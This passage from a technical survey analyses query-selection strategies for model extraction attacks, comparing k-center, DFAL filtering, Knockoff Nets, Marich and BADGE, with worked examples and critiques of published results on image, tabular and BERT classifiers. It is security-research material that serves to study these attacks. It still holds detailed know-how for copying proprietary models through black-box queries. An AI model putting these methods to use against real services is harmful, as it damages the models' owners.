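Sener and Savarese's practical method departs from their theory. They prove a limit on how fast a convolutional network's loss can change as the image changes, but only for a loss based on the distance between probability vectors. In their experiments, they train with cross-entropy instead and measure distances between the network's internal activations rather than between images. The limit can also be very large. It is √(C − 1)/C multiplied by α once for every layer, where C is the number of classes and α is the largest sum of the absolute input weights of any neuron. With ten classes, 16 layers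 and α = 2, that gives about 19,700. The theorem is a reason to try k-center, but experiments are needed to show whether it works in extraction.

### k-means and k-medoids

Clustering is another way to spread queries. In k-means, the attacker looks for k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each pool input to its nearest centre. A centre is an average of several inputs and usually isn't in the pool, so the attacker queries the pool input closest to it. In k-medoids, the centres must be pool inputs, and the attacker minimises the sum of unsquared distances.

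A sum gives weight to every input, so clustering puts more centres where the pool is dense. The covering radius depends only on the worst-covered input, so k-center goes to outliers. Suppose a pool has 1,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a single point at 3, and the attacker can query two points:

| Queries near | Sum of squared distances | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | about 26 | 2.25 |
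| 0.5 and 3 | about 83 | 0.5 |

An attacker using k-means would choose the first pair and ignore the outlier. An attacker using k-center would spend half the budget on it.

That query is wasted if the outlier is a corrupted file, but it may be useful if the outlier is the pool's only image of a frog. Sener and Savarese found k-medoids ineffective on their image sets, and thought this was because the initial random sample already covers dense regions well, so the extra labels do little for rarer inputs. That reasoning is weaker in extraction, since inputs that are rare in the attacker's pool may not resemble anything in the victim's data.

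Clustering lets the attacker choose every query in advance when the distances don't depend on the substitute. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), the victim classifies the nodes of a graph. The attacker groups nodes into one cluster per query in the budget and picks the node closest to the centre of each. The distances come from an encoder, a network that turns each node into a list of numbers. The encoder either has random weights or is trained without labels on the attacker's own data, so the attacker can choose the queries without the victim's answers.

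Some methods combine clustering with a preference for unusual inputs. Karmakar and Basu (*Marich*, 2023) report that the method in *In Defense of Core-set* (2022) clusters inputs and then picks from the sparse parts of each cluster, on the theory that inputs there have higher loss and entropy. They therefore class it as a variant of uncertainty sampling, although the paper's title presents it as a core-set method.

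### The choice of distance

All of these methods depend on how the attacker measures distance. The simplest option is to compare raw inputs, but the distance between two images' pixel values often has little to do with their content. Shifting a photograph of a truck a few pixels to the left can change most of its pixel values, while photographs of a truck and a frog against the same dark background may have similar ones.

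Attackers can also compare inputs by their features, the internal activations of a neural network. A network pretrained on other data can supply these before the attack starts, and they stay fixed throughout. Sener and Savarese instead use the final fully connected layer of the network they are training, so the distances change each time they retrain it. Karmakar and Basu similarly use the substitute's representation of each input when they test k-center in extraction.

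Pal and colleagues use k-center to spread queries across the substitute's predictions, so they measure the distance between two photographs by comparing the class probabilities the substitute assigns to them. Two photographs that look alike are far apart if their probabilities are very different, and a photograph of a dog and one of a bridge count as duplicates if their probabilities are the same.

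This can lead k-center to the same uncertain inputs that boundary sampling would pick. Suppose there are three classes, and the attacker has already queried one input from each that the substitute is certain about. Their probabilities are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the pool also holds these inputs:

| Substitute's probabilities | Distance to the nearest queried input | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
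| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.10 |

K-center and entropy sampling both pick the three-way tie, and at this point they rank the whole table in the same order. Next, k-center picks the input at (0.67, 0.33, 0), which is 0.47 from its nearest query, because the two-way tie is only 0.41 from the three-way tie. Entropy sampling picks the two-way tie next, but if the pool held a hundred more three-way ties, it would pick all of those first.

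Coverage and boundary sampling therefore differ less in this attack than their names suggest. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) even describes Pal and colleagues as combining k-center with active learning to select uncertain samples. That may be loose wording, since their attack also has entropy and DFAL versions, but the example shows that k-center can select uncertain samples without them. It also means that two papers testing "k-center" can be testing quite different rules.

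Probabilities describe an input only coarsely when there are few classes. With two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, each input gets a single number between 0 and 1. If an attacker spreads a batch of 1,400 queries evenly over that range, neighbouring queries differ in probability by about 0.0007. Differences that small probably come more from chance in training the substitute than from the reviews themselves.

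### Where coverage wastes queries

Greedy k-center doesn't use the victim's answers directly. In the earlier example, after the attacker has queried 0, 2 and 10, the points 1 and 9 are each at distance 1 from the nearest queried point, so k-center ranks them equally. Suppose the victim answered "low" at 0 and "high" at both 2 and 10. Then 9 is probably "high", but 1 lies between a "low" and a "high" and could be either. A boundary method would query 1, but k-center might pick 9. The victim's answers can affect k-center's choices only if the attacker computes distances using the substitute model, which learns from those answers.

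In a fixed feature space, k-center also tends to pick inputs that are irrelevant to the victim, such as blank images or diagrams in a pool of photographs. Sener and Savarese limit this by letting their optimisation program leave 0.01% of the unlabelled inputs uncovered, or ten in a pool of 100,000. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter in an attack on classifiers of tabular data. The attack generates candidate inputs and discards any whose distance to the nearest seed exceeds the 90th percentile of the distances between seeds and their nearest neighbours. From the rest, it repeatedly chooses the candidate farthest from the inputs already collected. The filter keeps queries close to realistic data, but it would also exclude a valid region of the data that contained no seeds.

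Distances computed from the substitute are unreliable when the substitute is inaccurate. If the seed set contained no frogs, an early substitute may give frogs the same probabilities as cats, and k-center will treat the frogs as already covered. Boundary sampling has the same blind spot. In a pretrained network's features, the frogs would probably still form a separate group, so k-center would select some of them.

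There is some evidence that k-center needs good features. Sener and Savarese found that its advantage was larger when the network also learned from unlabelled images, which they attribute to better features. In Karmakar and Basu's extraction tests on CIFAR-10, k-center scored about 3.5 percentage points below random selection when the substitute was a convolutional network, and only about 0.2 points above it when the substitute was a pretrained ResNet18. The 3.5-point gap was roughly the size of the variation between runs.

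The amount of computation depends on the size of the pool and the choice of distance. In Pal and colleagues' attack with a budget of 20,000 queries, the attacker has queried 14,600 inputs by the start of the last round and has about 85,000 left to choose from. Finding the nearest queried input for each of these takes about 1.2 billion comparisons. The attacker must repeat this every round because retraining the substitute changes all the distances. This is manageable with ten probabilities per input, but comparing small colour images pixel by pixel, at 3,072 numbers each, would take about 300 times as much arithmetic. Fixed features also take longer to compare than ten probabilities, but the attacker can reuse the distances from earlier rounds and compute only the distances to new queries.

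## How can coverage and boundary sampling be combined?

Boundary sampling can fill a batch with near-copies of one image, and coverage sampling can spend queries on inputs that the substitute already classifies correctly. To avoid both problems, an attacker can apply one method to the inputs selected by the other. The attacker can also use the victim's answers to learn which parts of the pool to query, or use a distance measure that accounts for uncertainty.

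### The DFAL and k-center filter

In each round, Pal and colleagues use DFAL to shortlist the ρ unqueried inputs nearest the substitute's boundary, then run greedy k-center on the shortlist to choose k varied inputs to query. As in their plain k-center attack, k-center uses the substitute's probabilities for each input.

The size of DFAL's shortlist, ρ, sets the balance between the two rules. If ρ = k, k-center selects the whole shortlist, so the attacker is doing pure boundary sampling. If ρ is the size of the remaining pool, DFAL removes nothing, so the attacker is doing pure k-center.

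A small example shows what happens in between. It uses margins for the filter instead of DeepFool distances, because they are easy to compute by hand. The victim has three classes, and the attacker has already queried one input, to which the substitute gives the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Six inputs remain in the pool:

| Input | Substitute's probabilities | Margin | Squared distance from the queried input |
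|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.355 |
| B | 0.49, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.372 |
| C | 0.48, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.380 |
| D | 0.05, 0.52, 0.43 | 0.09 | 1.088 |
| E | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.603 |
| F | 0.01, 0.02, 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.639 |

When limited to two queries, margin sampling picks A and B. Both are on the border between classes 1 and 2, and the squared distance between them is only 0.0002, so the second query adds very little information.

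K-center picks F first, because it is farthest from the queried input. With the filter set to ρ = 4, only A, B, C and D are on the shortlist, and k-center picks D first. The remaining squared distances to the nearest chosen or queried input are then:

| Input | Pure k-center, after picking F | Filter with ρ = 4, after picking D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| B | 0.372 | 0.370 |
| C | 0.380 | 0.353 |
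| D | 0.543 | picked |
| E | 1.603 | filtered out |
| F | picked | filtered out |

Pure k-center picks E next, so both of its queries are inputs that the substitute already classifies with at least 96% confidence. The filter picks B, narrowly ahead of A and C. Its two queries are on different borders, with D between classes 2 and 3 and B between classes 1 and 2.

The result depends heavily on ρ:

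| ρ | Inputs on the shortlist | Inputs picked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, A |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | D, B |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | E, C |
| 6 | all six | F, E |

At ρ = 3 the filter is too narrow to admit any input from the other border. At ρ = 5 it admits E, which k-center then selects. The attacker could also reverse the order, using k-center to shortlist four inputs and then keeping the two with the smallest margins. That gives C and D, again one on each border, but a shortlist of five gives A and C, so the attacker still needs to choose a good width.

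The example probably overstates the filter's benefit, because the attacker has queried only one input so far. If the attacker had also queried E and F, pure k-center would pick C and D, one on each border, without any filter. The filter may therefore help most in early rounds, before the attacker has queried confident examples of every class, but the substitute's boundary is also least reliable then.

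### How wide should the filter be?

In their 2019 preprint, Pal and colleagues call the shortlist length, ρ, configurable and set it to the total query budget. Each of their ten batches is 7% of the budget, so the shortlist is always about 14 times as long as the batch. With this setting, the combined strategy had the highest agreement in 8 of the 15 image experiments in the published paper.

However, tying ρ to the budget changes how strict the filter is. With a budget of 10,000, the shortlist contains about 10% of the unqueried pool in the first round. With a budget of 30,000, it contains about 31% in the first round and 38% in the last. If the combined strategy does better at one of these budgets, the reason could therefore be either the budget itself or the strictness of the filter.

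Shortlisting a fixed number of inputs is also a crude way to select those near the boundary. If only 5,000 inputs in the pool are close to it, a shortlist of 20,000 will consist mostly of inputs that aren't. If 60,000 are close, the filter will discard most of them because of small differences in distance. An attacker could set a maximum distance instead, but would have to choose it, and the right value might change as the substitute improves.

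The filter works well only with several classes. With two classes and a margin filter, every shortlisted input has probabilities close to (0.5, 0.5), so k-center can barely distinguish one input from another. Measuring distance with a pretrained network's features instead would avoid this.

Filtering first reduces the number of comparisons k-center has to make, from 1.2 billion to about 290 million in the last round of an attack with a budget of 20,000 queries. But the attacker still has to run DeepFool on the whole unqueried pool, which will usually take far more time than the filtering saves.

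### Learning where to look: Knockoff Nets

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, use the victim's answers to learn which kinds of image to send. They treat this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler learning from payouts which slot machine to play. Each slot machine corresponds to a label attached to images in the pool, such as one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. These labels need not match the victim's classes.

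Each label z has a score H(z), which determines how often the attacker draws it. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Draw a label, where the probability of drawing z is π(z) = exp(H(z)) / Σ exp(H(z′)), with the sum taken over all labels.
2. Send the victim a sample of images with that label.
3. Compute a reward r from the answers, and compare it with the recent average reward r̄.
4. Update the scores. For the label drawn, add α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z)). For every other label z′, subtract α(r − r̄)π(z′).

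Here α is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has drawn the label. The paper's update for the other labels has a plus sign, but the gradient bandit algorithm it cites uses a minus sign, so that a good reward for one label makes the others less likely.

Suppose the victim identifies bird species and the pool has two labels, "bird" and "vehicle", both with a score of 0. The attacker draws "bird" and gets a reward of 0.8 when the recent average is 0.5. The score for "bird" rises to 0.15 and the score for "vehicle" falls to −0.15, so the probability of drawing "bird" again rises from 50% to about 57%. With 1,000 labels, learning about each one separately would take many queries. Orekondy and colleagues therefore arrange the labels in a tree, from coarse to fine, so that a good result for one kind of bird also makes the attacker more likely to draw other birds.

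They consider three rewards, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1 and add together when they use more than one:

- Certainty is the margin between the victim's top two class probabilities.
- Diversity is the sum of recent increases in the victim's average probability for each class, ignoring classes whose average has fallen.
- Loss measures how far the substitute's answer is from the victim's.

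The certainty reward favors larger margins, which is the opposite of boundary sampling. Orekondy and colleagues reward certainty because it suggests that an image resembles the victim's training data. This makes sense for a bird classifier and a pool of everyday photographs, where an attacker choosing at random would use many queries on dogs and cars. Boundary sampling doesn't address this problem, since a substitute may well be uncertain about a car because it isn't a bird.

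The loss reward is closer to boundary sampling, although it targets inputs that the substitute gets wrong instead of inputs where its prediction is uncertain. It can work alongside the certainty reward. For example, an image that the victim classifies as a sparrow with high confidence and the substitute classifies as a finch earns a high reward on both. But the two rewards can conflict if the attacker measures loss by cross-entropy, as Orekondy and colleagues do when training the substitute. Cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the victim's output, so the loss reward favours ambiguous images, which the certainty reward penalises. If the victim gives an image the probabilities 0.51, 0.47 and 0.02, the certainty reward is only 0.04, but the loss is 0.78 even if the substitute matches the victim exactly.

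Orekondy and colleagues report that the learned policy made queries more efficient "in certain settings". They also found that random photographs from a different distribution already produced a good substitute, which may have left little room for improvement. How much the policy can learn probably depends on how well the pool's labels relate to the victim's task. ImageNet included 42% of the classes in their general object classifier but none of the five in their diabetic eye disease classifier. It is hard to see which ImageNet label would be most useful for copying the eye disease model.

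The attacker has to choose the labels, the tree, the mix of rewards, how many images to send at each step and how far back to average. The labels are the greatest burden. Pal and colleagues criticise the method for needing a well-annotated pool, although Orekondy and colleagues suggest that clusters could replace human labels. The method also works best when the victim returns soft labels. If the victim returns only its top class, the certainty reward is 1 for every image and can't help the attacker choose between them.

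The tree of labels may matter less than the rest of the adaptive strategy. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* found no official code for the strategy, so it used its own version with a single level of labels and got results similar to the original ones. Later work doesn't always use all the rewards either. The attack in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses only the loss reward. A result for "Knockoff Nets" may therefore not come from a strategy that combines certainty, diversity and loss.

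### Three filters in a row: Marich

Karmakar and Basu designed Marich for victims that return only hard labels. It applies three filters in each round. Let B be the number of inputs that pass the first, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the shares that pass the other two:

1. Entropy: keep the B unqueried inputs for which the substitute's entropy is highest.
2. Gradient: for each of these, compute how the entropy would change with each number in the input. Group the resulting gradients with k-means, using one cluster per class, and keep the γ₁B inputs whose gradients are closest to the cluster centres.
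3. Loss: among the inputs already queried, find those on which the substitute disagrees most with the victim, again one per class. Keep the γ₁γ₂B candidates closest to them, and send those to the victim.

The last filter is indirect because the attacker can't compute the loss on an input before querying it. It relies on the assumption that a candidate resembling a past mistake is likely to be another mistake. Karmakar and Basu order the filters from fastest to slowest, so that the slower ones handle fewer inputs. Choosing 100 inputs from 4,500 took 1.8 seconds with the entropy filter, 10.6 with the gradient filter and 41.6 with the loss filter.

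With γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 0.8, as in all the Marich experiments, the filters reduce 250 candidates to 200 and then to 160. The first shortlist is about 1.6 times as long as the final batch, compared with 14 times for Pal and colleagues, so Marich is much closer to pure boundary sampling. If the 250 inputs with the highest entropy are all near-copies of one image, so are the 160 that the attacker sends. The nearest equivalent in the six-input example is ρ = 3, which was too narrow to reach the other border.

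It is also unclear whether the gradient filter makes the batch more varied. As printed, the formula keeps the inputs with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the cluster centres. For m centres c₁ to c_m with average c̄, and an input with gradient g:

‖g − c₁‖² + … + ‖g − c_m‖² = m‖g − c̄‖² + a constant

The input with the smallest sum is therefore the one closest to the average of the centres. If two centres are at −1 and 1 on a line, an input at 0 has a sum of 2, while inputs at −1 and 1 each have a sum of 4. The formula selects the input in the middle, which belongs to neither cluster, so it tends to discard unusual gradients. Choosing some inputs near each centre separately would give the variety that Karmakar and Basu intend, and their code may do this. The loss filter's formula has the same form, so it tends to select candidates near the average of the past mistakes.

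The theory behind Marich doesn't fully match the algorithm either. In Karmakar and Basu's derivation, the attacker maximises the substitute's entropy minus its loss against the victim. Taken literally, this favours queries on which the two models already agree, whereas the loss filter selects queries on which they disagree. Selecting for disagreement seems sensible, but the derivation doesn't justify it.

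Marich nevertheless did well in Karmakar and Basu's experiments. The table shows the substitute's accuracy on the victim's task. "Best single rule" is the highest score among random selection, k-center, entropy, margin and least confidence (which picks the inputs with the lowest top probability).

| Victim, substitute and pool | Random | K-center | Entropy | Best single rule | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
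| Linear digit classifier, copied with a linear model and handwritten letters | 46.9% | 47.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 74.0% |
| Same victim and substitute, small photographs | 69.2% | 56.3% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Convolutional digit classifier, copied with a convolutional network and handwritten letters | 82.5% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, copied with a small convolutional network and ImageNet | 40.7% | 37.2% | 40.1% | 42.1% | 56.1% |
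| Same victim and pool, copied with a pretrained ResNet18 | 70.5% | 70.7% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
| BERT news classifier, copied with BERT and other news text | about 76% | 70.5% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 85.5% |

Marich came first in all six settings, but its lead ranged from 1 point to 21. When the attacker used a pretrained network to copy the CIFAR-10 victim, the accuracy of every rule rose by more than 15 points and Marich's lead almost vanished. For BERT, the average lead was 6 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 6 points for Marich and nearly 13 for entropy. With ten runs each, a lead of that size could easily be due to chance. Some of the numbers are also uncertain, since Marich's result with the small photographs is 86.83% in the main text but 81.06% in the tables.

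The results for agreement were less one-sided. Karmakar and Basu describe Marich as ranging from almost the same as the competing rules to about 30% better. They didn't compare it with the DFAL and k-center filter because they class Pal and colleagues' attack among those that need the victim's full probabilities. But Pal and colleagues ran their main experiments with hard labels, so the comparison would have been possible. Marich's results show that it can beat simple rules, but not that it combines coverage and boundary sampling better than the DFAL and k-center filter does.

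Marich has more settings than the DFAL and k-center filter. Karmakar and Basu fixed γ₁ and γ₂, but searched for good values of the seed size, batch size, number of rounds and batch growth rate. A real attacker would find this search hard to copy, because every trial run uses queries and the attacker has no test set from the victim's task for comparing the results.

### A single measure for both aims: BADGE

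BADGE (Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings) needs no filter. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed it for ordinary active learning in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*. It represents each input by how much, and in what direction, labelling that input would change the network.

The attacker can't know the label in advance, so BADGE provisionally uses the network's own top class. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the final layer. If h is the list of features that enters that layer, p_i is the probability of class i and ŷ is the top class, the part of the gradient for class i is:

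g_i = (p_i − 1)h if i = ŷ, and g_i = p_i h otherwise

Placing these parts end to end gives the input's gradient embedding, whose length reflects the model's uncertainty. For E in the earlier example, the numbers that multiply h are (0.02, −0.04, 0.02), so the embedding is close to zero. For D they are (0.05, −0.48, 0.43), so its embedding is about 13 times as long as E's if the two inputs have features of the same length. The embedding's direction depends on which classes are in doubt and on the features, so it differs between borders and between different-looking inputs on the same border. The gradient for the top class is never longer than the gradient for the true label, which is why the paper's title refers to lower bounds.

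BADGE chooses the batch with k-means++, a method normally used to pick starting points for clustering. It picks the first input at random, then draws each later one with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its embedding and the nearest one already picked. Confidently classified inputs have embeddings near zero whatever their classes, so BADGE treats them as near-duplicates. The squared distance between E and F is 1.79 for k-center but only 0.006 for BADGE, again assuming that both methods use the same features. Long embeddings that point in different directions are far apart, so BADGE favours inputs that are uncertain in different ways.

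Under this measure, two inputs with almost the same probabilities can be far apart if they lie on opposite sides of a border. A and B are such a pair, because the top class is 1 for A and 2 for B. The vectors that multiply h are (−0.50, 0.49, 0.01) for A and (0.49, −0.50, 0.01) for B, which point in nearly opposite directions. If all six inputs have the same features and BADGE picks A first, it has a 61% chance of picking B or C next and only a 22% chance of picking D. K-center compares probabilities, so it treats A and B as duplicates, but BADGE can query one input on each side of the same border.

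In Ash and colleagues' experiments, BADGE did as well as or better than the alternatives across different data sets, networks and batch sizes, while the other methods tended to do well only in some settings. That consistency would help an attacker, who can't easily test several rules before choosing one. But Ash and colleagues trained each network on labels for its own task. In extraction, the pool may consist mostly of irrelevant photographs, and the substitute's uncertainty about those is less informative about the victim's task.

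BADGE has little to tune beyond the batch size, since it has no filter width and no weights for combining rewards. The quality of its embeddings still depends on the substitute's features. The embeddings can also be large. With ten classes and 512 features, each has 5,120 numbers, compared with the ten probabilities that Pal and colleagues use for k-center. K-means++ also spreads out each batch without accounting for earlier queries, so BADGE relies on retraining to make the substitute confident about inputs like those already queried.

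### What an ablation must show

If a combined strategy beats random selection, the gain might come from one of its parts, or from something else that changed along with the selection rule. An ablation tests this by removing or replacing one part at a time, while keeping the victim, pool, seed set, batch size, budget and training procedure the same. For the DFAL and k-center filter, it would need these runs:

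| Run | Shortlist | Choice from the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | whole pool | random |
| Pure DFAL | the k inputs nearest the boundary | all of them |
| Pure k-center | whole pool | k-center |
| DFAL, then random | the ρ inputs nearest the boundary | random |
| Random, then k-center | ρ random inputs | k-center |
| Combined strategy | the ρ inputs nearest the boundary | k-center |

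The combined strategy must beat "DFAL, then random", not just pure DFAL, to show that k-center helped, because choosing at random from a long shortlist also breaks up groups of near-copies. In the six-input example with ρ = 4, three of the six possible pairs include D, so a random choice would cover both borders half the time.

Similarly, the combined strategy must beat "random, then k-center" to show that DFAL helps, because even a random shortlist removes most of the outliers that k-center might pick. Pal and colleagues' main results include random selection, pure DFAL and pure k-center, but neither of these half-random runs.

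The attacker should also try several values of ρ. If combining the rules helps, some intermediate value should beat both extremes by more than the variation between runs. Picking the value that scores best on the test set and reporting that score would exaggerate the gain, so the attacker should choose ρ using separate data, such as the pool images that Pal and colleagues set aside for validation.

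Marich without its other two filters is entropy sampling, so comparing the two methods is the closest thing to an ablation. On the linear digit classifier with handwritten letters, those filters appear to add almost 25 points. This is surprisingly large, because with the same substitute and 160 queries each, the two methods would choose from the same 250 inputs and share at least 70 queries. The batches could diverge more in later rounds, but differences in tuning or training might also explain part of the gap. Running Marich without the gradient filter, and then without the loss filter, while still reducing 250 candidates to 160, would show where the gain comes from.

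BADGE and Knockoff Nets need different tests. One test of BADGE would scale every embedding to the same length, which would remove the information about uncertainty. Another would pick the longest embeddings, which would remove the preference for variety. For Knockoff Nets, the attacker could use each reward alone and then all three together. A further run with a constant reward would leave every score at its starting value, and so show what the attacker gains from drawing images by label alone.

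## What did the direct comparisons on image classifiers find?

Pal and colleagues tested the combined DFAL and k-center filter against DFAL alone, k-center alone, entropy and random selection on the same victims. The combined filter performed best more often than any other rule, but on the three image sets in their 2020 paper it averaged the same as k-center. Later studies changed the victims, the pool or the budget, and their results differ on which rule is best.

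### Five rules on the same victims

The three victims classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB traffic signs, and returned only hard labels. The attacker picked queries from 100,000 ImageNet photographs, with a total budget of 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 or 30,000. The attacker used 20% of each budget for validation, 10% for the seed set and the rest for ten rounds of selection. For random selection, the attacker skipped the rounds and trained the substitute once. The substitute had the same architecture as the victim, a network with 12 convolutional layers, so that a mismatch between networks couldn't affect the comparison.

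The table shows agreement, in percent, at three of the five budgets:

| Data set | Queries | Random | Entropy | K-center | DFAL | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 91.64 | 94.64 | 95.80 | 95.75 | 95.40 |
| MNIST | 20,000 | 95.90 | 96.77 | 96.47 | 96.84 | 97.65 |
| MNIST | 30,000 | 97.36 | 97.38 | 97.95 | 97.80 | 98.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75 | 63.36 | 64.20 | 62.49 | 61.52 |
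| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 71.38 | 72.99 | 72.97 | 71.52 | 73.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82 | 76.75 | 78.26 | 77.00 | 78.36 |
| GTSRB | 10,000 | 67.72 | 67.30 | 70.89 | 72.71 | 70.79 |
| GTSRB | 20,000 | 79.49 | 80.07 | 83.59 | 83.43 | 84.29 |
| GTSRB | 30,000 | 83.84 | 85.49 | 85.93 | 83.98 | 86.71 |

Pal and colleagues compared the strategies on three data sets at five budgets each. Of these 15 settings, they found that the combined strategy did best in eight, k-center in five and DFAL in two. They conclude that k-center and the combined strategy are the best choices for images.

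A count of wins treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 2 points. Averaging the published scores over the 15 settings gives a different picture (the gains are arithmetic):

| Rule | Wins | Average gain over random | Settings below random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0.4 points | 6 |
| DFAL | 2 | 1.3 points | 2 |
| K-center | 5 | 1.8 points | 1 |
| Combined | 8 | 1.8 points | 2 |

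The combination averages 0.5 points above DFAL alone and 0.01 points below k-center alone. Adding k-center therefore seems to have helped DFAL a little, but the combination was no better on average than k-center alone.

All these gains are small compared with the gain from a larger budget. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 random queries raised agreement by 7.9 points on average, more than four times the best rule's gain over random selection. The number of queries the combination saved varied a lot between datasets. On the traffic signs, the combination did better with 20,000 queries (84.29%) than random selection did with 30,000 (83.84%). On MNIST, 15,000 queries chosen by the combination (97.64%) beat 30,000 random ones (97.36%). On CIFAR-10, the combination's score at 20,000 queries is about what random selection would reach with 22,600, assuming random selection's score rises evenly between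 20,000 and 25,000.

### The combination against k-center

In their 2019 preprint, Pal and colleagues report a fourth image set, Fashion-MNIST, which is missing from the 2020 paper. This table includes it and shows the combination's agreement minus k-center's, in points (arithmetic):

| Data set | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.40 | +1.98 | +1.18 | −0.21 | +0.23 |
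| CIFAR-10 | −2.68 | +0.19 | +0.50 | −0.48 | +0.10 |
| GTSRB | −0.10 | −1.48 | +0.70 | −0.40 | +0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +2.14 | +4.42 | +2.03 | +1.37 | +0.48 |

On each of the first three data sets, the combination does worse than k-center at 10,000 and 25,000 queries and better at 20,000 and 30,000. It is hard to see why the budget would have this effect. The shortlist that DFAL passes to k-center grows steadily with the budget, which might produce a steady trend or a single peak, but not a result that switches back and forth.

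On Fashion-MNIST, the combination won at all five budgets. On average, it beat k-center by 2.1 points, DFAL by 4.5 and random selection by 12.0. With 10,000 queries it reached 73.51%, more than random selection reached with 30,000 (71.57%). Leaving this data set out weakened the published case for the combination. With it included, the combination wins 13 of 20 settings and leads k-center by 0.5 points on average.

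That overall lead comes entirely from Fashion-MNIST, where agreement was unusually sensitive to other experimental choices. Doubling the number of rounds raised the combination's agreement on Fashion-MNIST by 5.3 points, but raised the best rule's agreement by less than 1 point on each of the other data sets. In another test, Pal and colleagues queried the whole pool and replaced the victim with a larger network, keeping the substitute the same. Agreement fell from 84.17% to 73.35% on Fashion-MNIST and by 0.8 to 4.9 points on the other data sets. A 2-point lead on Fashion-MNIST is therefore weaker evidence than it would be on MNIST.

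### How much of this could be chance?

Pal and colleagues give a single score for each setting, with no error bars and no mention of repeated runs. Nor does *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) mention any. It does give the sizes of the test sets, which are 10,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 12,000 for the traffic signs. These allow a rough estimate of the error that comes from the choice of test images. For an agreement of p measured on n images:

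standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 73% agreement on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores, it is about 0.63 points, so a gap must exceed about 1.3 points (twice the standard error) to be convincing. The same calculation gives a minimum gap of about 0.5 points for MNIST and 0.9 for the traffic signs.

Only four of the 15 gaps between the combination and k-center in the 2020 paper are that large. The combination is clearly ahead on MNIST at 15,000 and 20,000 queries, and k-center is clearly ahead on CIFAR-10 at 10,000 and on the traffic signs at 15,000. The calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both substitutes were tested on the same images. Comparing their answers image by image might show that a few more of the gaps are too large to explain by the choice of test images.

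Training adds more variation because the outcome depends on the seed set and the network's random starting values. In the preprint, Pal and colleagues restart training from the same starting values in every round, so an unlucky start could affect a whole attack.

This variation appears to be substantial. A larger budget should give a closer copy, but across the four data sets, agreement fell in 11 of the 80 steps from one budget to the next. The largest fall was on Fashion-MNIST, where the combination's agreement went from 83.24% at 20,000 queries to 80.83% at 25,000. This fall is more than four times the standard error, so the test images are unlikely to explain it. The combination's wider shortlist can't fully explain it either, because k-center fell by 1.75 points at the same step. Each budget is a separate attack with its own seed size and batch size, so the attack with 25,000 queries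 doesn't continue the one with 20,000.

If a single run can be off by 2 points, most of the gaps between k-center, DFAL and the combination could easily be due to chance. The evidence that careful selection beats random selection is stronger, especially on the traffic signs, where k-center and the combination did better than random at every budget, by 3.3 and 3.2 points on average.

### Other victims and smaller budgets

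Schmidl (2021), in *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, tested the same five rules on more victims. The thesis uses five architectures as victims (VGG16, VGG19, AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNet101), each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the ten most common classes of traffic sign. The substitute was always a VGG16, the pool was again ImageNet, and the budgets were 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. That makes 45 settings. Counting the highest score in each gives:

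| Data set | Entropy | K-center | DFAL | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, ten classes | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 20 | 19 |

Only the MNIST results and, less clearly, the traffic-sign results support Schmidl's conclusion that the combination works best. On CIFAR-10, k-center reached 64.85% agreement with the VGG16 victim and entropy reached 63.89%, but the thesis names the combination as the best rule, citing its 63.79% from the same column. The combination beat DFAL in only one of the 15 CIFAR-10 settings and trailed it by 1.2 points on average.

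K-center did much worse here than in Pal and colleagues' experiments. Most of the difference comes from the two smaller budgets, which Pal and colleagues didn't test. The table shows the average gain over random selection across the 15 settings at each budget, in points (arithmetic):

| Rule | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.3 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| K-center | 6.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| DFAL | 13.2 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
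| Combined | 13.4 | 10.3 | 2.7 |

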